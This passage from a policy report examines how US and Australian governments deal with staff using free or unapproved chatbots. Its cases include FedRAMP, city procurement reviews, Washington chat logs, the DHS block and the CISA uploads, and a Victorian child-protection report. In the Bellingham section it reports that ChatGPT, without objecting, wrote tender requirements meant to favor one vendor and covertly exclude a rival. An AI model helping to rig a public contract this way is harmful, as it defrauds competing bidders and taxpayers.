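Agencies had reviewed some of the 247 services they reported, so not all of them were unapproved in the sense used for AI tools. One official said that FedRAMP took so long that the agency had issued its own ATO while the supplier was still going through it. Officials at two agencies could not find an authorized supplier that met their needs. Another official said that compliance cost suppliers too much and that suppliers would not attempt it without enough federal demand. These officials were describing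 decisions by their agencies to bypass a slow program. The survey would probably have missed an employee who signed up for a tool without telling anyone, because each agency's chief information officer or security chief had to approve its answers.

OMB's enforcement of FedRAMP was weak. OMB tracked how much agencies used the program by reviewing data from the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public list of cloud services in the program. It did not collect data on the services agencies used outside the program, and GAO found that it had not held agencies accountable for using them. GAO recommended that OMB do both, and OMB neither agreed nor disagreed.

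By the time of GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the 24 agencies' FedRAMP authorizations had risen from 926 in July 2019 to 1,478 in April 2023. OMB had also begun asking for quarterly reports, but for the last three months of 2022 nine agencies, including GSA itself, still reported using services outside the program.

The fall from 15 agencies to nine is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The earlier figure came from GAO's own survey, while the later one came from agencies' reports to OMB and excluded the Department of Defense. The departments of the Treasury and Veterans Affairs also told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, yet neither was among the nine. They may have been describing a different period, or their reports to OMB may have been incomplete. GAO noted that OMB had not yet ensured that the reports were complete and accurate.

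In September 2023 OMB and GSA agreed on a follow-up process that would require an agency using a service outside FedRAMP to contact the program office and begin authorization. They had not fully implemented the process by the end of that year, so the government still lacked a working way to enforce the 2014 deadline nearly a decade after it passed.

### The redesign makes approval faster

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and OMB issued new rules for it in July 2024. Most changes since then have aimed to speed up approval. According to FedRAMP (2025), nearly 90 services had been waiting for authorization in a year when the program planned to complete only 50. A new supplier could expect the whole process to take two or three years. Suppliers told GAO they had spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million to get authorized, though they did not all count the same costs.

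In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with security data that a supplier's systems produce automatically. Authorizations were already rising under the old process. FedRAMP completed 49 in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and GSA (2025) counted 114 in the first ten months of fiscal 2025. Only four services had completed the 20x pilot by then.

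AI products received priority. A second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, was open to them and a few other groups (FedRAMP, 2026). In May 2026 the program renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced its impact levels with classes A to D. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full 20x certification in Class C, which roughly matches the old moderate level.

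Faster approval should now give some agencies less reason to go around FedRAMP, if they did so because slow approval left them without an authorized product. But the number of certifications measures only how many products agencies may choose from, not what their staff use.

Certification also does not ensure that an agency keeps monitoring a service afterwards. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of them. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the security reports that suppliers sent.

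FedRAMP also remains separate from purchasing. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a supplier does not need an existing certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A signed contract therefore does not prove that a service has passed the security review.

### How agencies signed agreements for free tools

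FedRAMP covers security but does not settle what terms govern a free tool. The government had been working on that question since 2008, when agencies wanted to use YouTube and similar sites whose standard terms conflicted with federal law.

GSA negotiated for a coalition of agencies. Nextgov's *GSA signs deals for agencies to use social networking sites* (2009) reported in March that GSA had reached agreements with Flickr, Vimeo, blip.tv and YouTube after nine months. By April it had added Facebook, MySpace and several others. Each agreement amended the company's standard terms for federal users. The company gave up its demand that the government cover its losses, accepted that federal law governed claims, and agreed to limit advertising on agency pages.

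According to GSA's guide *Federal-compatible terms of service agreements*, the government did not consider these agreements to be government contracts or procurements under the FAR, because the tools were free and involved no appropriated funds. This supports the view that a free chatbot sign-up is not an acquisition either.

GSA negotiated terms that agencies could adopt, but each agency's lawyers had to review them and the agency had to sign them before staff could open accounts. At the Department of Health and Human Services, one communications office signed for the whole department, according to HHS's *Terms of Service Agreements*.

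Only someone with the proper authority could sign. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on click-wrap terms arose partly because a Department of Commerce employee had registered with three free image sites to download pictures for a database. The employee had no authority to accept the sites' terms, and in the office's view the lack of an upfront cost did not change that. An official who opens a free chatbot account today is in much the same position.

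The negotiated terms were not always good. In 2009 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that some agreements let companies track visitors to government websites for advertising (EPIC, *Privacy and Government Contracts with Social Media Companies*).

### Could the same method cover a free chatbot?

An agency could probably use this method for a free chatbot if it opened the accounts itself. The supplier would amend its public terms for federal users, and an authorized official would sign. GSA's program is no longer active, so an agency would have to negotiate alone or persuade GSA to restart it. The terms would also have to be different, because the social media agreements mostly concerned material that agencies wanted the public to see, while an agency using a chatbot would need promises about model training, storage, deletion and access to the conversation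 log. A supplier might see little reason to make those promises for a free product when it already sells agencies an enterprise account, in some cases for a dollar.

Accounts that staff open under their own names are much harder to cover, because the supplier has to know which accounts the special terms apply to. It could apply them automatically to anyone who registers with a government email address, which would protect officials who had never heard of the agreement. This seems the most promising way to adapt the idea, but it depends on the supplier's cooperation and would not cover officials who sign up with a private address. Even with a government address, the agency would not control the account unless the agreement also gave it administrative access.

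### What a chatbot changes

The reasons agencies gave GAO probably apply to AI as well. Staff who can't find an approved tool that does the job, or who face a wait of a year or more, have a motive to look elsewhere. Reporting also remains weak, as missing authorizations for AI at the Department of Agriculture show.

18F used many of its tools as a team, whereas a chatbot is just as useful to someone who tells nobody about it. A messaging service or shared document is useful only if colleagues know about it, and a tool that a whole team knows about tends to end up on a list. An inspector general who repeated the 18F evaluation for chatbots might find no inventory to start from. This difference matters more than the fact that a chatbot needs no installation. Hootsuite, one of 18F's unapproved tools, also ran in a browser, so a ban on installing software would not have stopped it.

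Chatbots also fit poorly with the way FedRAMP classifies services, which is by how much harm would follow if their data leaked, became corrupted or went missing. This works well for a payroll system, which holds the same kind of data every day. But a chatbot holds whatever its users paste into it, so an official can put a highly sensitive file into a service that the agency approved only for routine information. Slack had some of this problem too, since people can type anything into a message, but chatbot users have more reason to supply whole documents because a chatbot needs the text of a letter to summarize it.

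Such use is harder to detect on private phones. An agency can block a website on its own network and search its own computers, but it can do neither with an employee's phone on a mobile connection. The closest parallel at 18F is that staff used 27 personal email accounts for government business without copying the messages to their official accounts, although GSA's rules required them to. Some of those emails contained login details and a draft letter to members of Congress. The recipient of an email may keep a copy or mention it to somebody, but when an official pastes the same letter into a chatbot on her phone, the supplier may hold the only other record.

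## Free and low-cost AI in American cities

US federal agencies must authorize information systems regardless of price. Some American cities have no such rule, and in those cities a tool's price largely determines whether anyone reviews it. Johnson and colleagues give the fullest account of how this works, based on seven cities across all four regions of the country.

The researchers interviewed 19 city employees, most of them from IT or innovation departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They asked the employees to describe, step by step, how their city would buy an AI system. They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies, risk assessment forms and contract templates they could get, mainly to check what the employees had told them. For example, when employees said cost thresholds were important, the researchers looked up the thresholds in each city's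 handbook.

### Which steps a cheap tool skips

A full purchase in the study has six steps: planning, solicitation, vendor selection, contracting, deployment and oversight. A city that piggybacks on another government's contract skips the solicitation and often the negotiation. An employee who acquires a tool below the cost threshold, as every free tool is, skips both, along with the panel that compares vendors, and just starts using it.

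The GovAI Coalition launched publicly in March 2024, halfway through the interviews, with more than 150 member agencies. Cities use its purchasing templates, such as the AI FactSheet and the template agreement, in tenders and contracts. When an employee signs up for a free tool, those steps are missing, so neither document is used and the supplier's terms apply unchanged.

The templates had mixed results even in full tenders. Vendors often refused to complete the FactSheet, saying the answers were their intellectual property. When vendors did answer, cities did not always know how to interpret the numbers. A privacy manager said her department asked for a statistical measure of a model's performance without knowing what value would be good enough.

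Olivia, a procurement director (all names in the paper are pseudonyms), explained that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. Much of the risk of an AI tool comes from what staff type into it and what they do with the results, whatever it costs, so the assumption is less sensible for AI than for simple goods like pencils. A low price can count in a tool's favor, because city staff see themselves as stewards of residents' taxes. One chief information officer spoke enthusiastically about a generative AI pilot that had cost his city $5.

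Adrian, an IT director in a large city, described an employee who had used a free AI transcription tool that lacked what he called "a consensual model for data collection". Using it could have disclosed residents' information or confidential city business to the vendor, which could then have used the material to improve its models. Adrian did not report an actual leak. An expensive transcription service with strict data terms would have faced more scrutiny in his city than this free tool did.

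Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools reach cities without a formal tender. This is an informed impression, based on interviews rather than a count of purchases. Purchases would have been hard to count. One interviewee believed that their city "has never purchased anything AI related", while colleagues there said that it had.

### What city IT departments can see

Cities handled small purchases very differently. In Adrian's city, departments such as the police had long run their own affairs and did not have to consult IT before buying technology. His office often learned about cheap tools only after somebody had bought them. In another city, every employee had to open a ticket for an IT review before buying new software.

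Mari, a senior IT manager, worked in a city with a broader rule, which sent "anything involving a company or vendor" through a central procurement review. The rule included donations, because even a gift comes with a scope of work and a contract. Such a review would probably have caught the predictive software that Palantir gave the New Orleans police. The review is less suited to a consumer account, which has no scope of work and no contract for the city to sign. The rule may well cover such an account, but the reviewers learn about it only if the employee tells them.

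Hana, an IT analyst, worked in a city that had built its AI review into a long-standing online purchasing system. She was fairly confident in it, saying "if there is some kind of AI system, we're going to catch it". The researchers had no way to test her estimate, and it concerns only tools that somebody asks to acquire, so the system could catch all of those requests and still miss employees who use AI without making one.

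A city can also change what counts as procurement. New York City's definition covers the work of obtaining goods and services even when the city pays nothing, which makes it wider than the federal definition of acquisition. Such a definition gives reviewers a clear basis for examining donations and free pilots, but they still need another way to find out which employees have opened accounts.

### AI reviews outside the purchasing process

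Three of the seven cities set up a separate AI review, partly because they knew that tender questions and contract clauses missed so much. An employee who wants an AI tool submits a form or ticket, and IT staff trained to assess AI examine the request. They often carry out a risk assessment, which shapes what the city asks of the vendor. In some cities, a high-risk rating leads to further requirements, such as rules on how staff may use the system, public reporting and regular monitoring after deployment.

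Such a review can cover free tools because it does not depend on a payment. One reviewer said a low-risk request could get approval by the next day. Speed matters because slow approval gives staff a reason to bypass the process, as several federal agencies had done with FedRAMP.

The reviews still relied on purchasing systems to identify cases. Hana's city could require a review because requests already passed through one central system, which was uncommon. In most of the other cities, IT staff became involved only once a formal solicitation had begun. A review that starts then misses AI that staff adopt without a solicitation, as do the purchasing rules it was meant to supplement.

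Reviewers also differed in their power to stop a purchase. Rebecca, a data and analytics officer, worked in a city where a council policy made the review mandatory. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere often lacked that authority, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. In many cities, a risk assessment had no automatic consequence.

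The study's sample skewed toward large cities because the researchers started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. Large cities' practices probably do not represent most local governments, and smaller places may well have weaker reviews. The interviews also ended in June 2024, before most governments had signed enterprise deals for chatbots, and a city that supplies an approved chatbot gives its staff less reason to find their own. Finally, the interviewees were people who oversee technology, so they could report only the unapproved use they had noticed, and the study could not show what ordinary employees were typing into chatbots.

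### Chat logs from Everett and Bellingham

Some of that evidence came from Washington State a year later. Nate Sanford, a reporter for public radio station KNKX and television station Cascade PBS, used the state's public-records law to ask nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations. He received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Bellingham and Everett because they answered fastest and most fully.

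Everett paid for standard ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees who asked for them, while other staff used the free version. The city's purchasing records would therefore have shown at most four subscriptions. The records request produced logs from nearly every department in both cities. Some conversations dated back to 2023, and Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, said that early adopters among the staff had begun experimenting on their own initiative.

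Most uses were mundane, such as fixing spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails, but some were more consequential. A Bellingham official pasted in an email from an elderly resident who could not afford his utility bill and asked for a sympathetic reply. An Everett employee used ChatGPT to write large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money, along with more than 20 letters of support for other people to sign.

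The logs also contained material that should not have been there. One Bellingham IT employee gave ChatGPT the city's code for tracking homeless encampments and asked for help debugging it. Records officers had to redact much of that conversation because publishing it could have exposed the city to cyberattack. Sanford (2025) reports in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that they also redacted a detective's chat about an open case and performance reviews from Everett's police. In each case, an employee had already given an outside company the information that the city withheld from the public.

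Employees started much of this use themselves, but it was not unapproved, because neither city had banned ChatGPT at the time. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, described a "permissive approach" that let staff choose their tools. The rule that applied to the encampment code governed staff conduct. Burdick said the city's training made clear that staff should not enter confidential information into generative AI tools. At least one employee did so anyway, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the city noticed before the records request.

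Everett's mid-2024 guidance told staff to label AI-generated material that they released to the public for policy decisions, but they did not follow it consistently. In spring 2025, Mayor Franklin sent a member of Congress a letter supporting a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt. The letter did not mention this, and Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her.

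Human review worked better than either rule. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist, but staff often caught such errors. Everett's council approved a long-term city plan containing large passages of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. People who knew the subject had read the drafts, and that kind of check does not depend on how the city obtained the tool.

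By August 2025, Everett was telling staff to use only the government version of Microsoft Copilot and to apply for an exemption to use anything else. It was also modeling a full AI policy on a template from the GovAI Coalition. This template probably does more to govern the use of free accounts than the coalition's contract clauses can, because it addresses employees directly. Bellingham also encouraged Copilot but still allowed other chatbots. Its draft AI policy came partly from ChatGPT, and seven of the ten guiding principles appear to borrow from the chatbot's text.

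### The Bellingham tender

One set of conversations led to an investigation. In January 2025 a Bellingham employee took charge of replacing the city's utility billing software. After five vendors gave demonstrations, the employee wrote to a colleague that VertexOne, a Houston company, was "by far everyone's strong preference" from a technology perspective. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026), the employee then asked whether the city could skip a tender and use a contract that the city of Kent was drafting with VertexOne. Bellingham's purchasing manager refused because of how Kent had run its own process, and said Bellingham would have to follow its standard procedure.

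The employee drafted the tender with ChatGPT's help. It included 350 requirements for bidders to answer, at least 16 of which matched ChatGPT's output exactly. The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity, and two of the five it suggested went into the final list word for word. The employee later asked it to tailor a requirement to "exclude" Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT, which raised no objection at any point, produced a rule against software that relies on another company's platform. Origin's product partly did, and the rule also went into the tender unchanged.

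Bidding stayed open for 13 days, the legal minimum, and 13 companies applied. The employee sat on the selection committee, whose members all gave VertexOne a perfect score in every category except cost. VertexOne finished with 275 points and Origin came second with 190. VertexOne bid about $2.5 million over five years and Origin bid $1.45 million. Mayor Kim Lund approved the $2.7 million contract in June 2025.

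These facts do not establish that ChatGPT's wording decided the result. City staff seem to have preferred VertexOne before anyone wrote the tender, and the committee ranked Origin second despite the requirement aimed at it. The records contain no sign that the employee stood to gain financially. Andrew Hamilton, a procurement fraud lawyer, called the exchanges a "major red flag" but would not draw a legal conclusion without knowing all the facts.

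The city hired an independent investigator in December 2025, shortly after the reporters asked for comment. Lund called the allegations very serious and said that using AI "to circumvent the City's purchasing policies is not acceptable". She added that an initial assessment suggested "more context than what's available at face value", and that the city involves many people in a tender to reduce bias. She expected the investigation to finish in early 2026, but as of early December 2026 the city does not appear to have published a result.

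Procurement rules applied in full to this purchase. They worked once, when the purchasing manager refused the shortcut. After that, the city ran an open competition with a scoring committee, and the paperwork would have looked normal to an auditor. Rules written for buying AI would not have helped, because the city was buying billing software. The person writing the tender used the AI, and none of the three usual procurement controls covers that.

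Hamilton said that cases like this usually come to light through a whistleblower, because officials have wide discretion over requirements and can hide a bias in technical language. In this case, the chat log provided the evidence by recording what the employee was trying to achieve. An employee who had worked out the same requirements alone might have left no evidence. Sanford told the regional public broadcaster NWPB (*Unpacked*, 2026) that the case would probably have been impossible to detect without public records.

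### Where public-records requests fall short

A records request can reveal AI use that doesn't appear in purchasing files, but only if someone saved the conversation and the government releases it. Sanford's request returned no logs from elected officials. Lund said she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so her conversations were not saved. She called that work "transitory", a category she believes the state's retention rules exempt, and said she now logs in.

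Cities also depend on employees to search their own chat histories. Several of the logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, presumably because the city had just passed on the reporters' request. An employee could first delete a conversation they wanted to hide, and if they used a consumer account, the city would have no copy to check the export against.

Other governments have refused outright to release AI records. Colorado Springs declined to give a television station its mayor's chatbot conversations, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld prompts it had used in making policy. Both argued that the law protects internal deliberation. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg noted in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that no court had yet published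 a decision on how public records laws apply to officials' chatbot logs.

In the largest attempt so far to obtain officials' chatbot records, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments in fall 2026, asking for sessions that officials had used in making laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few conversations. The exception was Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, who handed over all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* reports that Spell had ChatGPT adapt another county's proposed rules on data centers for Kingsland. The council passed the result 3–0, and one member praised the drafting without knowing who had done it.

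Kingsland paid nothing for the account, so a city that reviewed every purchase would still have missed it. Researchers at Stanford now plan to file hundreds of similar requests and build a public archive of government chat logs, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. The archive would show much more about how officials use chatbots, but only some time afterward. In Bellingham, for example, the mayor ordered an investigation about six months after the city signed the billing contract.

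## The chatbot block at Homeland Security and its exceptions

Bellingham let its staff choose their own chatbots and seems to have learned what they typed only when reporters asked. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) kept closer control. It first let staff use a few commercial chatbots with public information, then banned them and provided an in-house chatbot. In summer 2025, while the ban was in force, the acting head of the department's cybersecurity agency got permission to use ChatGPT and reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents. Nobody had bought anything, but security systems raised alerts.

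### From permission to prohibition

DHS at first welcomed commercial chatbots. In a memo dated October 24, 2023, its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, wrote that the department "must enable and encourage" staff to use them responsibly. He told FedScoop that there was "clear demand" for ChatGPT and Claude 2. FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance* reports that the memo provided for a list of "conditionally approved" tools, which included ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bing Chat and the image generator DALL-E 2. Staff could use them only with "open-source information", meaning information already public.

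Officials reviewed a tool's security and terms of service before approving it, and employees had to seek permission, take training and sign rules of behavior. *Use of Conditionally Approved Commercial Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (DHS, 2023), published that November, assessed the privacy risks. According to MeriTalk, the department considered that the training and rules only "partially mitigated" them.

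The list covered use as well as buying, much like the earlier lists of approved social media. Its weakness was relying on employees to keep non-public material out of the chatbots. In early 2025, Biometric Update reported that the department's inspector general had found oversight of the approved chatbots insufficient despite the training and signed rules. The inspector general also praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and taking stock of its AI, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

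By then DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced it on December 17, 2024, for about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, explained that staff could use commercial tools only on public information, whereas DHSChat applied the same technology to non-public data in a secure environment. DHS built the chatbot internally but presumably pays a supplier for the underlying models, so procurement may still matter.

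A January 2025 directive then set out how DHS should buy, test and operate AI and report incidents. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the uses the directive banned, such as relying on AI output alone to deny someone government benefits.

DHS had withdrawn its permission for commercial chatbots by June 25, 2025. On that day the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members that a new department policy required them to stop using such tools for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) does not give the department's reason, but it contrasts commercial tools with federal ones that provide "a secure environment" for sensitive information. Members could instead use DHSChat, CamoGPT or NIPRGPT, federal chatbots that were free to them. DHSChat accepted personal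 data, law-enforcement material and documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information.

DHS also enforced its policy by blocking ChatGPT on its network. The block already applied to all employees in May 2025, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

### What Politico's sources said and what CISA said

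The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, helps defend federal networks against hackers. Madhu Gottumukkala joined it in May 2025 and became its acting director. On January 27, 2026, Politico reported, citing four unnamed DHS officials, that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025.

According to the officials, Gottumukkala asked CISA's chief information office for access to ChatGPT soon after he arrived. He uploaded documents that were marked "for official use only" but not classified. The uploads set off several automated alerts meant to catch the theft or accidental disclosure of government files. Senior DHS officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had done any harm, and Gottumukkala met with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber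 Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) repeats one official's remark that he had "forced CISA's hand" to get access.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". According to Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, CISA said that it blocked the chatbot by default but had granted temporary exceptions to some employees, including Gottumukkala. The published excerpts of CISA's statement include nothing about which documents he uploaded.

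The two accounts also differ on dates. CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, while Politico's sources described alerts in the first week of August. Both could be right if the systems flagged the uploads two or three weeks late, which would have been too late to stop them. If he was still uploading in August, CISA's date is wrong and he may have kept using ChatGPT after his exception ended.

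Nobody has published a reliable count of the documents. Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, says there were "at least four" and cites a letter from Senator Charles Grassley, but the letter gives no number. Freestone may have confused the number of documents with the number of Politico's sources, which was four.

The review's outcome is not public either. India Weekly reported that it was unclear what the reviewers had concluded or whether anyone had been disciplined. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* reports that the review found no file was classified, but other outlets attribute that to the officials who spoke to Politico.

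Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5 (Grassley, 2026). He asked for the documents, the review's findings and the basis for the exception. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He set a deadline of February 19, but no reply appears to have become public by early December.

### Which control worked

No procurement control applied to the upload. Gottumukkala used a public chatbot, and nothing in the reporting suggests that CISA had a contract with OpenAI covering his account. CISA therefore had only OpenAI's public terms to rely on.

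The block did some good before the alerts went off. Gottumukkala could not open ChatGPT on his work computer and had to ask for access, so CISA's IT staff knew he was using it. Everett had no such record for employees who used the free version. Once CISA granted the exception, however, the block no longer protected the agency's documents from him.

If Politico's sources are right, the alerts then detected the uploads. His use of the tool triggered them, so it made no difference that the account was public or that CISA had approved it. McCarthy's phrase "DHS controls in place" may refer to this monitoring, in which case the exception partly worked as CISA intended. DHS has not said what happened to the files, so it is unknown whether anyone corrected the result.

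Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) treats the case as shadow AI, meaning unapproved use, but Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. His use would be unapproved if he went beyond the terms of his exception, and CISA has not published those terms. The 2023 rules would clearly have forbidden the uploads, since the documents were not public. DHSChat would have accepted documents with the same marking, although it is unclear whether he had access to it at the time.

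Freestone distinguishes between governing a tool and governing its use. CISA could have done both by approving ChatGPT for public information only, or by setting its software to block marked files as well as report them. Grassley asked whether Gottumukkala had received any guidance on the scope of his use, and the answer would show how far he and CISA were each responsible for the failure.

Another weakness was that the head of CISA requested the exception from an office that reported to him. Purchasing offices have a similar conflict of interest when they must police the departments they work for. The alerts did not depend on anyone's willingness to refuse him, and two of Politico's sources said the review reached Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

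DHS has since adopted a much broader power to make exceptions to its AI rules. A revised version of the January 2025 directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date for waivers (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Gottumukkala's exception, by contrast, was temporary, according to CISA.

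### What blocks and alerts can see

When an employee's computer tries to open a web address, a network block compares the address with a list and stops the connection if it finds a match. This requires no information about what the employee wants to type.

Data-loss software checks the content of outgoing files and text for signs of sensitive material, such as the words "for official use only", strings of digits that look like Social Security numbers, or a match with a known document. Depending on its settings, it can record the event, warn the employee, alert the security team or stop the transfer. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the organization has to run the software on the employee's computer or decrypt the traffic as it passes through the network.

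The table shows what the two controls can usually do. Results vary with the settings, and a false alarm may look just like a leak until someone reads the file.

| What the employee does | Network block | Data-loss software |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a marked file to a listed chatbot from an office computer | Stops it | Seldom needed, because the connection fails |
| Does the same under an exception | Lifted for this employee | Can flag or stop the file |
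| Uses a new chatbot that is not on the list | Misses it until somebody adds the address | Can flag a marked file if it checks unlisted sites |
| Retypes a sensitive passage in other words | Stops it on listed sites | Often misses it, because the marking is gone |
| Uses an AI feature inside permitted office software | Lets it through | May treat it as ordinary use of the software |
| Uses a private phone on a mobile connection | Has no effect | Sees nothing, unless the employee first sends the file from a work system |

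The third case has happened. Alastair Paterson, who runs the security company Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Pentagon staff had reportedly used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days after its launch before the department blocked it. An agency can avoid this delay by blocking every chatbot except those it has approved, but it still has to identify which sites are chatbots.

AI features inside permitted software are harder to block. They may use the same web addresses as the word processor or email program around them, so blocking those addresses would also stop ordinary work. An agency can often switch the features off in the software's settings instead, if it knows they exist.

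Neither control works on private phones, and departments differ on whether their written rules cover them. The Department of the Interior (2026) applies its policy to all employees who use generative AI in their official duties, whatever the device. It defines a data leak as data leaving an approved "trust boundary", meaning the set of systems the department trusts with that data. Under this definition, the CISA uploads were a leak unless the exception had extended the boundary to public ChatGPT. By contrast, the Department of Transportation (2026) limits its policy to AI "implemented on DOT information systems", which seems to leave out a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

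### Do blocks drive use out of sight?

Critics of blocks argue that employees who want a chatbot will use one anyway, and that a ban moves them from office computers the agency can monitor to phones it can't. This is plausible at DHS, where thousands of employees had taken the training and were using commercial tools by the end of 2024. A ban a few months later is unlikely to have ended their interest. A block also does not reduce the pressure that leads people to use unapproved AI. Carl Wearn of the security company Mimecast told ITPro that they turn to it because they "are under pressure to move faster".

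ITPro's article cites a survey by BlackFog, another security company, in which 49% of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval, often sharing sensitive data with free versions. This shows that unapproved use is common, but not that blocks cause it, because the reported figure does not separate workplaces that block chatbots from those that don't. BlackFog also has an interest in a high number because it sells protection against data theft.

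Defenders of blocks reply that the most serious leaks involve whole files, which are mostly on work computers. An employee can easily describe a problem to a chatbot on her phone, but getting a 50-page contract onto the phone takes effort and may set off an alert. Wearn's remark that there is "no malicious intent" in most cases supports this reply, because a small obstacle can stop someone who is merely in a hurry. The privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria evidently thought blocking worthwhile, since it ordered a government department to do it.

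The CISA case is consistent with the reply but is weak evidence for it. The man who reportedly leaked the documents was one of the few employees the agency had exempted from its block, as we would expect if the block was stopping everyone else. But the case would look the same if other employees were leaking documents from their phones, because no system would have raised an alert.

Both sides may be right, because a block can push short questions onto private phones and still prevent most uploads of whole documents. If so, it suits an agency that mainly worries about leaked files better than one that wants to know how its staff use AI. Logs of blocked connections cannot settle this, since they count failed attempts in the office but don't record what people do next. Anonymous staff surveys before and after a block would be better evidence, though they depend on honest answers.

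DHS already had an approved alternative, DHSChat, when the Coast Guard announced the ban, and cheap government-wide licenses have since given other agencies a similar option. Within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is also building STELLA, a platform meant to give its developers access to language models with built-in logging and security checks. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE expected a first release in summer 2026, but the department's July inventory still listed the system as not yet deployed.

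## Personal data entered into ChatGPT in Victoria and New South Wales

Two Australian state agencies each discovered that a worker had entered personal data into ChatGPT. One was a child protection employee in Victoria, and the other was a temporary worker in New South Wales whom the agency at first called a contractor. Neither agency had authorized ChatGPT or supplied it under a contract, so no procurement control applied to what the workers entered. State privacy law still applied because it covers the personal information an agency holds, whatever software its staff use.

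### A doll in a court report

Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing runs the state's child protection service. When its workers think a child is unsafe at home, they can apply to the Children's Court for an order. They support the application with a report that assesses the risks to the child and the parents' ability to provide care. The court uses this report to decide whether the child needs protection and what kind.

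In about September 2023 a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft one of these reports. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders, and the department was seeking a long-term arrangement.

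One passage of the report described how the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. A later passage cited the same doll as a strength of the family, an example of the "age-appropriate toys" with which the parents supported the child's development. The department told OVIC that playing down the risk in this way could lead its staff to do too little to stop ongoing harm. The error changed no decision by the department or the court, and the department replaced the report.

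A team manager had reviewed and signed off the report before it went to court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and suspected that ChatGPT had been used, because the report's language was odd and its risk assessment was weak. The report also contained American spellings and sentences that made no sense. In Everett and Bellingham, staff who knew the subject often caught ChatGPT's mistakes. Here the manager missed the report's problems, so the sign-off was a weak safeguard.

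The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names first. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered personal information, including names. Colleagues had reportedly seen the worker enter clients' names while demonstrating the tool. The passages that appeared to come from ChatGPT also contained many names, and a worker trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back.

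This inference is reasonable, but nobody could check it against the prompts because the department could not see them. The worker had also resigned, which limited the department's inquiries. The child's mother, father and carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when the department told them about the disclosure.

### What the department could find out about other use

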